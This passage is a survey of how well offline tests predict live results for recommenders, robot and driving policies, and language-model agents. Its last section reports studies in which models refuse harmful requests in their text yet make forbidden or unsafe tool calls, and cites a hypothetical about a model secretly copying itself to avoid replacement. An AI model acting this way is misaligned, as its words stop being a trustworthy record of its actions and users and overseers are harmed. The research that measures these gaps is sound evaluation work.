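A log is biased toward the items that the old recommender showed, a problem called exposure bias. Recommending an item the customer never saw counts as a mistake in the offline test, even if the customer would have loved it. Beel and Langer argue that their data had a similar flaw, because researchers cite only a fraction of the relevant papers and don't know about the rest. A recommender that found better papers than the user had would score poorly. The list of works on academic writing is an extreme case, since people may want to read such a guide but have little reason to cite it. Krauth and colleagues removed exposure bias from their simulations by drawing the starting ratings at random, which may be one reason they found such a consistent correlation.

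Popularity bias can also raise offline scores. Many people choose popular items, so a system that recommends them will often match a hidden choice in an offline test. Maksai and colleagues point out that such recommendations have little effect on a live site because people have already seen the items elsewhere. For example, a front-page news story may be the best guess at what someone read yesterday, but recommending it to them now would be of no use.

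Time leakage gives the system information it would not have in live use. Suppose a customer bought a tent in May and tent pegs in June. If the evaluator hides the tent and leaves the pegs, the system can easily guess the tent from the pegs, but in May the customer had not yet bought them. Hiding items at random creates this problem throughout a log and favors systems that are good at exploiting later purchases.

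How well offline scores predict live results also depends on how much the candidates differ. *ZoRRO* (Kruse, Tofteskov and colleagues, 2026) compared three news recommenders, first offline on data from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet* and then live on its website for six days. The offline metric, AUC, is the chance that a recommender ranks an article the reader clicked above one the reader ignored.

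| System | Offline AUC | Live click-through |
|---|---|---|
| ZoRRO, a simple formula based on recency and similarity | 63.80% | 4.19% |
| NRMS, a neural network | 62.46% | 4.33% |
| Most popular articles | 59.70% | 2.96% |

The offline test correctly ranked the popularity list last but got the order of the two close candidates wrong. Those two had similar click-through rates when live, but 47% of ZoRRO's recommendations were general news, against 21% of the neural network's, which favored sport. An editor would probably care more about that difference than about the 0.14-percentage-point gap in click-through.

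An offline test also correctly predicted the direction of a large live effect. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) describes two versions of a recommender that traded some relevance for variety. Offline scores predicted a loss of relevance, and in a ten-day live test on about 400,000 users, click-through fell by 37% for one version and 46% for the other. The offline test used 10,000 mostly active users, while the live test included everyone. Using mostly active users to represent everyone is risky, given how the travel agency's results changed with experience.

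Different kinds of recommender are harder to compare offline than versions of one model, even when they differ greatly in quality, because biases in the data affect them differently. Docear's term-matching recommender and fixed reading list had almost nothing in common, and its offline test measured the difference in quality between them very inaccurately. Amazon's models were more alike, since they all ranked products for the same searches.

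Offline scores may also predict live results better for search than for discovery. Someone who types "two-person tent" has said what they want, so a past purchase after that search is good evidence of what the next shopper will buy. A person browsing a news site or a travel agency may have nothing specific in mind, and may value a suggestion because it is new to them. This could explain the contrast between Amazon and the other sites, but none of these studies tested it by running the same comparison in both settings. Even for search, agreement at Amazon fell to as low as 62% when the researchers changed the definition of relevance.

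### Attempts to improve the metrics

Kasalický and colleagues tried to correct for time leakage and popularity. They gave the system only the choices a person made before the hidden one, and they weighted each hit by p^(−β), where p is the item's popularity. With β = 0.3, a hit on an item 100 times as popular as another counts for a quarter as much. They tested both corrections on five live services, including a pet store and a video streaming site, with five models on each. The model with the highest ordinary recall also had the highest live click-through rate 12.86% of the time, less than the 20% expected from picking at random. With both corrections, the figure rose to 34.29%.

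These percentages correspond to 9 and 24 of the 70 combinations of five services and 14 list lengths. Only the services are independent of each other, so the evidence is weaker than 70 independent trials would provide. The researchers also chose the best value of β using the same data on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement would probably be smaller on a new service. Even with the corrections, the model that scored best on the metric was not the one that performed best live in about two-thirds of the combinations.

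Maksai and colleagues combined accuracy with three other metrics: diversity (how different the recommended items are), coverage (how much of the catalogue the system uses) and serendipity (whether recommendations are both unexpected and useful). They fitted a formula to live results and used it to predict the click-through rate in a later period. On swissinfo.ch, a formula based on accuracy alone had a typical error of 0.050 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.046 from assuming that the rate never changes. Using all four metrics reduced the error to 0.020. On the French news site lepoint.fr, the error was 0.054 with accuracy alone, 0.100 when assuming no change and 0.024 with all four metrics.

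The formula must first be fitted to live data. It differed between sites and between algorithms, and Maksai and colleagues found no version that worked everywhere. So the method is more useful for tuning a recommender that is already live than for judging one that has not yet been deployed.

They also tried replaying a log of random recommendations and keeping only the cases where the tested system would have made the same choice. For the first story on the list, the estimates rose and fell with the live results. But only 266 of 55,587 records were usable, and that number shrinks exponentially as the list gets longer.

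The metric also has to match the outcome the company cares about. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) trained one model for the German online retailer OTTO with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders. They tested five settings on randomly chosen groups of users over two weeks, with about 26.5 million impressions in total. When Recall@20 was 1% higher, click-through was 0.9% higher, but the share of clicks that led to an order was 0.2% lower. To predict units sold, they multiplied recall by the share of correctly recommended clicks that ended in an order. This combination was a significant predictor, but five settings of one model don't show that it would work for comparing different models.

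In *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), Netflix researchers estimated how much engagement each row of titles on the homepage adds, given that viewers might have found something else to watch without it. They used logs, weighting the records by the probability that the system would show a row. They then ran 11 A/B tests that removed rows and measured the lost engagement. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the live results (R² = 0.82). This is unusually good evidence that an offline method can predict the size of an effect as well as its direction. However, there were only 11 tests, and the researchers tried several estimators before settling on one, so the result may somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

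It is often unclear how much such corrections help. Alois Gruson and colleagues reported promising forecasts for Spotify playlists after correcting their logs for bias. But Peska and Vojtas note that Gruson's team did not compare these forecasts with ones from the uncorrected logs.

### Simulated users

A language model can also simulate a customer. The developer gives it a description of a person, drawn from real browsing history, and lets it click through the recommender's pages. Unlike a log, this method can show reactions to items that no real customer has seen. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, which proposed such tests for screening candidates, also found that the tests' rankings of recommenders stayed stable when the researchers changed how much weight they gave each kind of benefit to the user. Off-policy estimates were reliable only if the benefit being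 measured matched the behavior in the log.

Two papers from Woven by Toyota, a technology company, compare simulated users with real A/B tests. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) argue that the main problem with earlier simulations was that the language model did not understand what its actions would lead to. They trained a model to predict the page that follows each action, and then to explain why a real person's choice was better than the alternatives. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated person a daily schedule, a location, a mood and a budget, so the same person may want different things on a Monday morning and a Saturday night.

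Both papers report results for 55 past A/B tests on a large food recommendation platform. They compare the average number of pages that simulated users visited on each version of the recommender with the number real users had visited. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, the simulation used only information from before each test began. Both methods had a significantly higher rank correlation with the real results than earlier simulators did, but this does not show that either is accurate enough to replace a live test.

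*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* also reports a trial that deployed different recommender settings to real users. The settings with the best NDCG, the most widely used offline metric, raised the average viewing ratio from 0.521 to 0.535 and average satisfaction from 3.82 to 3.86. The settings that simulated users favored raised the viewing ratio to 0.589 and satisfaction to 4.24. If the result holds up on other platforms, simulated users would be a better way to choose among candidates than NDCG.

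Both papers recommend using simulated users to complement real ones. The simulation inherits the language model's cultural and social biases, and it may miss rare events or sudden changes in what people want. The model also sometimes generates false information about rare or recently added items, which a log of past choices covers least.

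## Do recorded-data and simulator tests predict how robots and self-driving systems perform?

Live trials are slower and riskier for robots and cars than for recommender systems, because a robotics team has to reset the scene after every trial and a self-driving car's mistake can kill someone. Developers therefore rely heavily on offline tests, including open-loop tests on recordings of people and closed-loop tests in simulators. In most published comparisons, error on recorded actions has predicted performance poorly. Simulators that closely copy the real setting have recently ranked robot policies in nearly the same order as real trials, although their success rates are often wrong. Almost all of this evidence concerns whether the system completes its task, and very little concerns whether it does so safely.

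### From a recorded action to a score

A recording of a person operating a robot contains what the cameras saw at each step and what the person did next. The usual open-loop score is the mean squared error (MSE) between the person's actions and the ones the policy chooses from the same images:

MSE = (1/T) Σₜ (âₜ − aₜ)²

Here aₜ is the person's action at step t, âₜ is the policy's action, and T is the number of steps. Tests of self-driving systems often use displacement error, the average distance between the system's planned positions and the human driver's actual positions.

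Both measures weight every step equally. Suppose a robot arm has to move to a bottle, grip it by the neck and carry it to a shelf, and the grip takes 10 of the recording's 200 steps. Policy P strays from the recorded path but grips accurately. Policy Q follows the path closely but closes the gripper 3 cm from the right place.

| Policy | Error while moving (190 steps) | Error while gripping (10 steps) | MSE, whole recording (cm²) | MSE, grip only (cm²) |
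|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 cm | 0.2 cm | 3.80 | 0.04 |
| Q | 0.5 cm | 3 cm | 0.69 | 9.00 |

Over the whole recording, Q looks more than five times as good as P, but Q would miss the bottle. P's detour is harmless but accounts for nearly all of its error. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop metrics often penalize valid alternatives like this one, and lists that among the reasons open-loop and closed-loop driving scores disagree. For example, a car that waits at a junction where the human driver went first gets a bad score, even if waiting was just as safe.

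### Early results from driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, a simulated town with traffic and pedestrians. They measured each model's steering error on recorded drives, then counted how many of 25 simulated trips it completed. In a town and weather not used in training, the correlation between steering error and completed trips was only 0.39 in magnitude. The researchers excluded the half of the results with the worst offline scores, which tends to lower a correlation, but a developer choosing among good candidates faces the same narrow range.

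Two of the models had similar steering errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips.

Changing the recordings raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. Adding images from two side cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, raised it to 0.77. These cameras show roughly what the car would see after drifting off course, so the test includes some of the situations that compounding errors produce. With the front camera alone, the best alternative formula reached 0.65. It checked only whether the model and the driver agreed on turning left, going straight or turning right. Another formula, which counted how often the model was off by more than a tenth of the driver's steering angle, identified the best-driving model in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 for MSE.

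*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that recorded-data and simulator tests can favor opposite designs. The study used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners two scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner forecasts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort while the planner drives for 15 seconds among vehicles that react to it.

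| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 77 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.77. PDM-Open had the best open-loop score, although it does not account for other vehicles. IDM, a set of rules for following the car ahead that is more than twenty years old, had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every learned planner.

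Dauner and colleagues also raised the open-loop score without changing the driving. nuPlan's controller acts only on the first two seconds of a plan, so they kept that part of PDM-Closed's plans and adjusted the rest to resemble human driving. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92.

The human driver's recorded path scores 100 in the open-loop test, but in the closed-loop test it scores 94 if the other vehicles also follow the recording and 80 if they react.

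### Driving scores that check for collisions

NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, does not measure resemblance to the human driver. It places a system's four-second plan among the recorded traffic and checks what would have happened. Its main score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for the time left before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that causes a serious crash scores zero however much progress it makes. The test is still open-loop, because the system never revises its plan and the other vehicles do not react to it.

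*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for 15 driving systems. Eight had scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Across the eight systems, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Bench2Drive driving score was 0.90.

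Displacement error predicted the driving score much less well. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the two across seven systems, where a perfect error measure would have −1. Recalculating the correlation from the paper's published figures for those systems gives only about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

The 0.90 is also uncertain because the eight systems differ in their cameras, training data and size, and the same system's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

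The safety parts of the NAVSIM score predicted the driving score less well than the progress part did. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with it, and collision avoidance had 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which left little variation to compare.

One system, SafeDrive, had the best results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but came fifth in the closed loop. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, since Bench2Drive can penalize driving too slowly. This explanation fits their data poorly, because SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than two of the systems that beat it in the closed loop. As the paper describes it, the version of the driving score used in this comparison also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it.

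*iPad* (2025) tested 20 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each of two variants of a driving system. Progress in the open-loop test correlated positively with closed-loop performance, but collision scores correlated negatively with it. The paper suggests this is because recorded vehicles don't react to the car. Neither study compared offline collision scores with the number of closed-loop collisions, so a system with a better offline collision score might still hit fewer things, even if its overall driving score is lower.

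As with recommenders, offline scores may work better for comparing similar systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a finding by the robotaxi company Waymo that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together in a regular pattern as developers add data and computing power. The pattern does not hold across different designs.

In all of these driving studies, the closed-loop results also came from a simulator. None of the studies measured driving on a road, so they show only how well one offline test predicts another.

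### The moments that decide a grasp

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, tried to solve the problem in the bottle example by counting errors only in certain parts of each recorded demonstration. An AI model marks the stretches where the robot handles an object, lines it up with a target or does something visibly difficult. The metric, CI-MSE, also smooths the policy's actions as the robot's own software would, and doesn't penalize small differences in timing.

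The researchers tested CI-MSE on 27 policies in a simulator with 49 tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for the error over whole recordings. The policy that succeeded most often also had the lowest CI-MSE, while the policy with the lowest whole-recording error succeeded 42.5 percentage points less often. Most of the improvement came from ignoring the unimportant parts of the recordings, which alone brought the correlation to −0.78.

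Whether the ordinary error ranked policies correctly depended on how the policies differed. It perfectly ranked five checkpoints from different stages of one training run. But among five policies trained on different amounts of data, its correlation with success was +0.90, so policies with lower error on the recordings usually performed worse. For the same five, CI-MSE had a correlation of −0.70, so lower error tended to go with better performance. An offline score can therefore misrank even versions of a single model.

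Huang and colleagues also tested CI-MSE on a real robot arm that poured water, arranged a computer mouse, folded a towel and unplugged something. They compared four policies on each task, in unfamiliar surroundings and separately with unfamiliar objects, for eight settings in total. CI-MSE ranked all four policies correctly in four settings; a random order would have a one in 24 chance of doing so in any one setting. It did better than the ordinary error in five settings, equally well in two and worse in one. When the robot had to unplug something in unfamiliar surroundings, both metrics had a correlation of +0.40, when it should have been negative.

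The results were weaker for folding and unplugging, where different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations. A policy that has learned one operator's habits can score poorly against another operator's demonstrations, even if it does the job equally well. The researchers also consider the metric less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory, and they do not propose it as a replacement for real trials.

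### What a simulator has to copy

A simulator can reveal the compounding errors that a recording hides, but the policy can also exploit anything the simulator gets wrong.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, measured how well simulator tests predict a robot's ability to find its way around a real room. They scanned a laboratory in 3D, built a virtual replica and ran nine navigation models in both places. Each model received the distance and direction to a goal and had to stop within 20 cm of it.

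The researchers first used the simulator with the settings from a 2019 research competition. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. For a measure that also rewards short paths, the correlation was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

The main cause was a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions. A virtual robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas a real robot stopped. Models trained in the simulator had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space that a real robot could not enter, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest route a real robot could take.

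After a few changes to the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path measure, and the number of pairs in the wrong order fell to 5. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best correlation for these same nine models, so the correlation would probably be somewhat lower for new models.

*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found an even larger contrast for robots that handle objects. On four tasks, real-world results had a correlation of −0.475 with results from CortexBench, a general-purpose simulated benchmark, and 0.895 with results from simulations built to resemble the real setup.

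### Weighing the ranking errors

A simulator that swaps two nearly equal policies does little harm, but one that puts a poor policy above a good one can ruin a project. Rank correlation treats both mistakes alike. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER, proposed mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to distinguish them. For n policies with real success rates R₁ to Rₙ,

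MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

The last term is 1 if the simulator ranks the two policies in a different order from the real-world results, and 0 if the order is the same. Each policy therefore contributes the largest real-world performance gap between it and any policy the simulator misranked it against.

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials, and three simulators test them.

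| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Rank correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 60% | 55% | | |
| Simulator X | 50% | 30% | 35% | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| Simulator Y | 35% | 50% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.133 |
| Simulator Z | 50% | 30% | 25% | 1 | 0 |

Simulator X swaps policies 2 and 3, whose real rates differ by 0.05. Policy 1 contributes 0 and the other two contribute 0.05 each, so the MMRV is 0.10/3, or 0.033. Simulator Y swaps policies 1 and 2, whose real rates differ by 0.20, so its MMRV is 0.40/3, or 0.133. The rank correlation is 0.5 for both, but only Simulator Y would lead a developer to choose the wrong policy.

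Simulator Z has a perfect MMRV even though all its success rates are 30 percentage points too low. MMRV, like rank correlation, therefore does not show whether the success rates are accurate.

### How closely simulators now match real robots

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a scene from a single video. It detects the objects, generates a 3D model of each, estimates their weight and friction, and places them in a physics simulator. The researchers used four easier tasks to test five general-purpose policies, and three harder tasks to test three policies with extra training. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.911, and the MMRV was 0.018. An earlier system, PolaRiS, had a correlation more than 0.59 lower for the same real-world policies.

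These results are strong, but each task had only three or five policies, and so few points can fall close to a straight line by chance. The average over seven tasks is more convincing than the result from any single task. PolaRiS does better when developers first give the policies some training on its simulated images, a step this comparison left out for both systems.

The highest correlation comes from *RoboWorld*, which uses a video model in place of a physics simulator. *RoboWorld* took the opening camera images from trials in RoboArena, a real-world benchmark with a public leaderboard, and let eight policies act in generated video for 30 seconds at a time. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, graded each of the 4,186 videos from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Replicating the benchmark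 took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

The correlation increased with the number of simulated trials, so the variety of scenes and tasks probably contributed to the result. The grading also helped, because GPT-4o gave the policy credit for progress it had made before the video model made an error. Video models sometimes make an object vanish, and a grader that recorded only success or failure would count that as the policy's failure. The simulated trials began from the same scenes as the real ones, so the study shows that the method can reproduce an existing ranking. It did not test whether the ranking would hold in places where nobody had run a robot.

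*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports less favorable results from comparing several existing simulators on equal terms. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. The researchers varied the lighting, image quality, object layout, wording of the instruction and object to be handled. The simulators' average rank correlations with the real robot were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. SIMPLER's creators had found strong correlations when they introduced it in 2024, so a simulator's good results with one set of policies and tasks may not carry over to another.

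There were too few real trials to rank the policies precisely. Each policy had five trials per task for each type of change, or about 45 across the nine tasks. With that many trials, a measured success rate of 50% could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction, enough to reverse the ranking of two policies of similar quality. Some of the disagreement with the simulators may therefore be noise in the real results.

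The study also compared how much different changes hurt the policies' performance. On the real robot, an unfamiliar object hurt performance most, followed by a new layout, while changes in lighting or image quality hurt it least. REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts hurt performance by far the most, so a developer who relied on it might work on the wrong weakness.

Giving the policies a little training in REALM before testing them raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Without this training, a policy may fail in the simulator only because the images look unfamiliar. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator still ranked the policies reasonably well, but it was worse at showing which changes would hurt them than it was with no training. The researchers suspect that the policies had begun to memorize the simulated task. A developer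 would need some real-world results to decide how much training to give.

Exact copies of the objects may matter less than realistic images and physics. When the researchers replaced a banana in REALM with a carrot, a cucumber and three other objects, the success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not. They tried this on only one task.

### Right order, wrong rates

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* ranked eight policies correctly but underestimated their success rates. It used Google's video model Veo and a two-armed robot, and covered five tasks, 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and more than 1,600 real trials.

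When the researchers changed the scene, predicted and real success rates were still correlated (0.86), but the predicted rates were again too low. The researchers used an image editor to add toys, a colored cloth or an unfamiliar object to the simulated table, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object the most.

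Ranawaka and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction. They compared one existing policy with two they trained on simulated data, using 13 tasks from that training and 7 new ones.

| Policy | Trained tasks, simulated | Trained tasks, real | New tasks, simulated | New tasks, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy for this robot | 30% | 28% | 37% | 26% |
| General policy plus simulated training | 51% | 45% | 45% | 29% |
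| Existing policy plus simulated training | 61% | 46% | 33% | 26% |

On the trained tasks, the simulator ranked the three policies correctly, but the last policy's 10-point lead shrank to 1 point on the real robot. On the new tasks, the simulator correctly identified the best policy but overestimated all three by 7 to 16 points. Training in the simulator probably raised two of the policies' scores there, but it cannot explain the 11-point overestimate for the policy that was not trained in it.

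If a factory required a robot to succeed at least half the time on the trained tasks, both trained policies would pass in the simulator and fail in reality. No standard correction exists, because Veo underestimated success rates and SimFoundry overestimated them.

RoboWorld does not address this question, because its progress score from 0 to 5 can rank policies without predicting how often a robot will finish the job.

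Task length also limits simulator tests. The Veo simulations lasted 8 seconds, and the researchers describe consistent video of a minute or more as a future goal. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) kept a video simulator stable for more than ten minutes and found that its results correlated strongly with real performance. Stable video allows longer tests, but small errors in the simulated physics still have more time to add up.

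### Little evidence on safety

A robot can have a high success rate and still behave unsafely. Kadian and colleagues stopped a trial after 40 collisions to protect the robot, so a robot that bumped into things 30 times on the way to its goal still counted as successful. In the CARLA experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, the distance a model drove between violations, such as collisions or driving on the sidewalk, had a correlation of 0.77 with completed trips but only 0.44 with the average share of the route covered. Closed-loop measures from the same drives can differ this much, so an offline score that predicts one may not predict another.

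The Veo study makes the most direct comparison of simulated and real safety. The researchers generated pictures of the robot's table containing a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and paired each with an instruction. A second AI model kept only the scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction, and where the instruction was ambiguous. For example, "Pick up the bottle" is ambiguous if there are several bottles and one is unsafe to handle. The researchers then ran their best policy in the generated video.

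In one simulated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and its gripper touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

These examples show that a simulator can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. But the study reports no rate of unsafe behavior, simulated or real, so it cannot show whether a policy that looks safer in simulation is safer in reality. The only real tests it describes are of scenes where the simulator had predicted a problem. Measuring how many hazards the simulator misses would require real tests of scenes where it had predicted no problem.

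A simulator could easily miss more hazards than it finds. Suppose it flags 20 of 1,000 scenes as unsafe, and the real robot is unsafe in all 20. If the robot is also unsafe in 5% of the other 980, the simulator has missed 49 hazards. Rebuilding only the flagged scenes for a real-world test would confirm all 20 but reveal none of the 49.

Veo's known weaknesses could cause misses of this kind. It has trouble simulating contact, particularly with small objects, and many injuries and breakages happen on contact. It also underestimates how often the robot succeeds, which is a cautious error when testing whether the robot can do the job but could make a safety test miss dangers. If the simulated robot fails to reach the red block, it will not touch the hand beside it, but the real robot might reach both.

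Real safety data are also hard to collect for the policies that most need testing. In the 2024 comparison of SIMPLER with real robots, the operators stopped testing one policy on drawer tasks after two trials because they thought it might damage the robot. That left too few real trials to check the simulator's predictions for that policy.

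## Do a language model's answers to test questions predict what it does as an agent?

Developers often judge a language model's safety by its answers to questions about what it would do. Several studies from 2026 asked models such questions and also gave them matching tasks to carry out with tools. The answers partly predicted the models' actions, but not well enough to rank the models or rule out harm.

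### What static tests ask

A static test asks a model fixed questions, gives it no tools, and grades each answer separately. A value questionnaire asks which principles the model holds or which outcomes it prefers. A hypothetical dilemma describes a situation and asks what the model would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to a potentially lethal situation and keeping the child safe and entertained. A truthfulness test asks questions that people often get wrong and checks whether the model's answers are true.

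A refusal set contains harmful requests, and the score is the share that the model declines. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), models complied with 21% of such requests overall, ranging from 8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B. A model that refuses to write something harmful is behaving well, though only in text, whereas one that picks the babysitter's safe option is only describing good conduct.

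### The argument that answers do not carry over

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers a language model gives on its own are unlikely to match its behavior inside an agent, because describing a choice differs from making it in four ways.

The inputs differ because a test question contains the relevant facts and almost nothing else. In the paper's example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it has to answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office chat and a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, and would have to work out that there was a decision to make.

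An agent also has more actions available. A test question may offer two options, while an agent with a keyboard and mouse can in principle do whatever a remote worker can, often through a series of steps that each look harmless. A tool's result or a user's objection can change what the agent does next. The agent's internal processing also differs, because the scaffold adds memory and prompts the model to plan.

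Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two reasons why a model's answers might match its behavior as an agent. The model might process a description of a situation just as it would the real situation, but this is unlikely because small changes in wording often change models' answers. Or the model might predict its own behavior and report the prediction. The prediction would then have to be correct and the report accurate, and they doubt both. The text used in initial training was written before the model existed, so it cannot describe that model's behavior, and later training does little to teach self-prediction. Training on human ratings can also teach a model to give answers that please people.

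People's answers can also fail to predict what they do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues in which people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas about harming one to spare several did not predict their decisions in a real dilemma.

### Which steps need data

Describing a choice is different from making it, so a good answer cannot guarantee good conduct. That part of the argument needs no experiment, but we need data to learn how much the four differences change what a model does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that this question is open. They also accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

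Part of their evidence concerns ability rather than willingness to misbehave. For example, they cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. A more capable agent can do more damage if it misbehaves, but it could be just as honest as before.

Doubts about self-report also matter less for refusal sets. Even if a model cannot predict its own behavior, one that won't disclose a patient's records in chat might also decline to look them up, because the same training shaped both decisions. Researchers can check whether the two decisions are correlated by giving models both tests.

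### The same request in chat and with tools

In an early comparison in October 2024, Kumar and colleagues gave harmful requests to GPT-4o in chat and to a web-browsing agent built on it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the model complied with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% as an agent.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version with mock tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. A program checked whether the model's tool calls broke preset rules, for example by requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. The last column of the table is derived from the other three.

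| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |

Chat refusal rates did not predict which of these models made fewer unsafe tool calls. Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. The rank correlation between refusing in chat and avoiding unsafe calls was −0.1, although five models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

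However, all five models were less likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat than on one they had not. Some of this association probably comes from the system prompts, which included safety reminders for a third of the requests in both versions. For requests refused in chat, the reminders lowered Llama's rate of unsafe calls from 37% to 11%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%.

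The tools may not account for the whole gap between the chat and tool versions, because only the tool versions named specific tools. A low rate of unsafe calls is not always a sign of good judgment. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 17,420 runs in six regulated fields. They compared each run's final text with the tool calls in the same run. Their results therefore show how far a developer can trust an agent's words as a record of its actions, but not whether a separate chat test would have predicted those actions. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text in 266 runs, but it had made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude had made one in 7% of the runs where it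 refused. When the prompt instead told the models to check that each action was authorized, this share ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

In most fields, the test counted any call to a tool that returns sensitive data as a violation, even if the model then withheld the data. If the shop's agent looked up the sister's address but refused to give it to the man, the test would still count a violation.

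With an ordinary system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Claude led mostly because it used no tools at all in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

Some newer models do not show the 2024 pattern. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls in response to harmful requests. Llama-4-Scout made 272, and in 137 of them it carried out the harmful action while refusing or objecting in text. GPT-5.4's result does not show that OpenAI fixed GPT-5.2's problem, because the two models were given different tests.

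### Asking a model to predict itself

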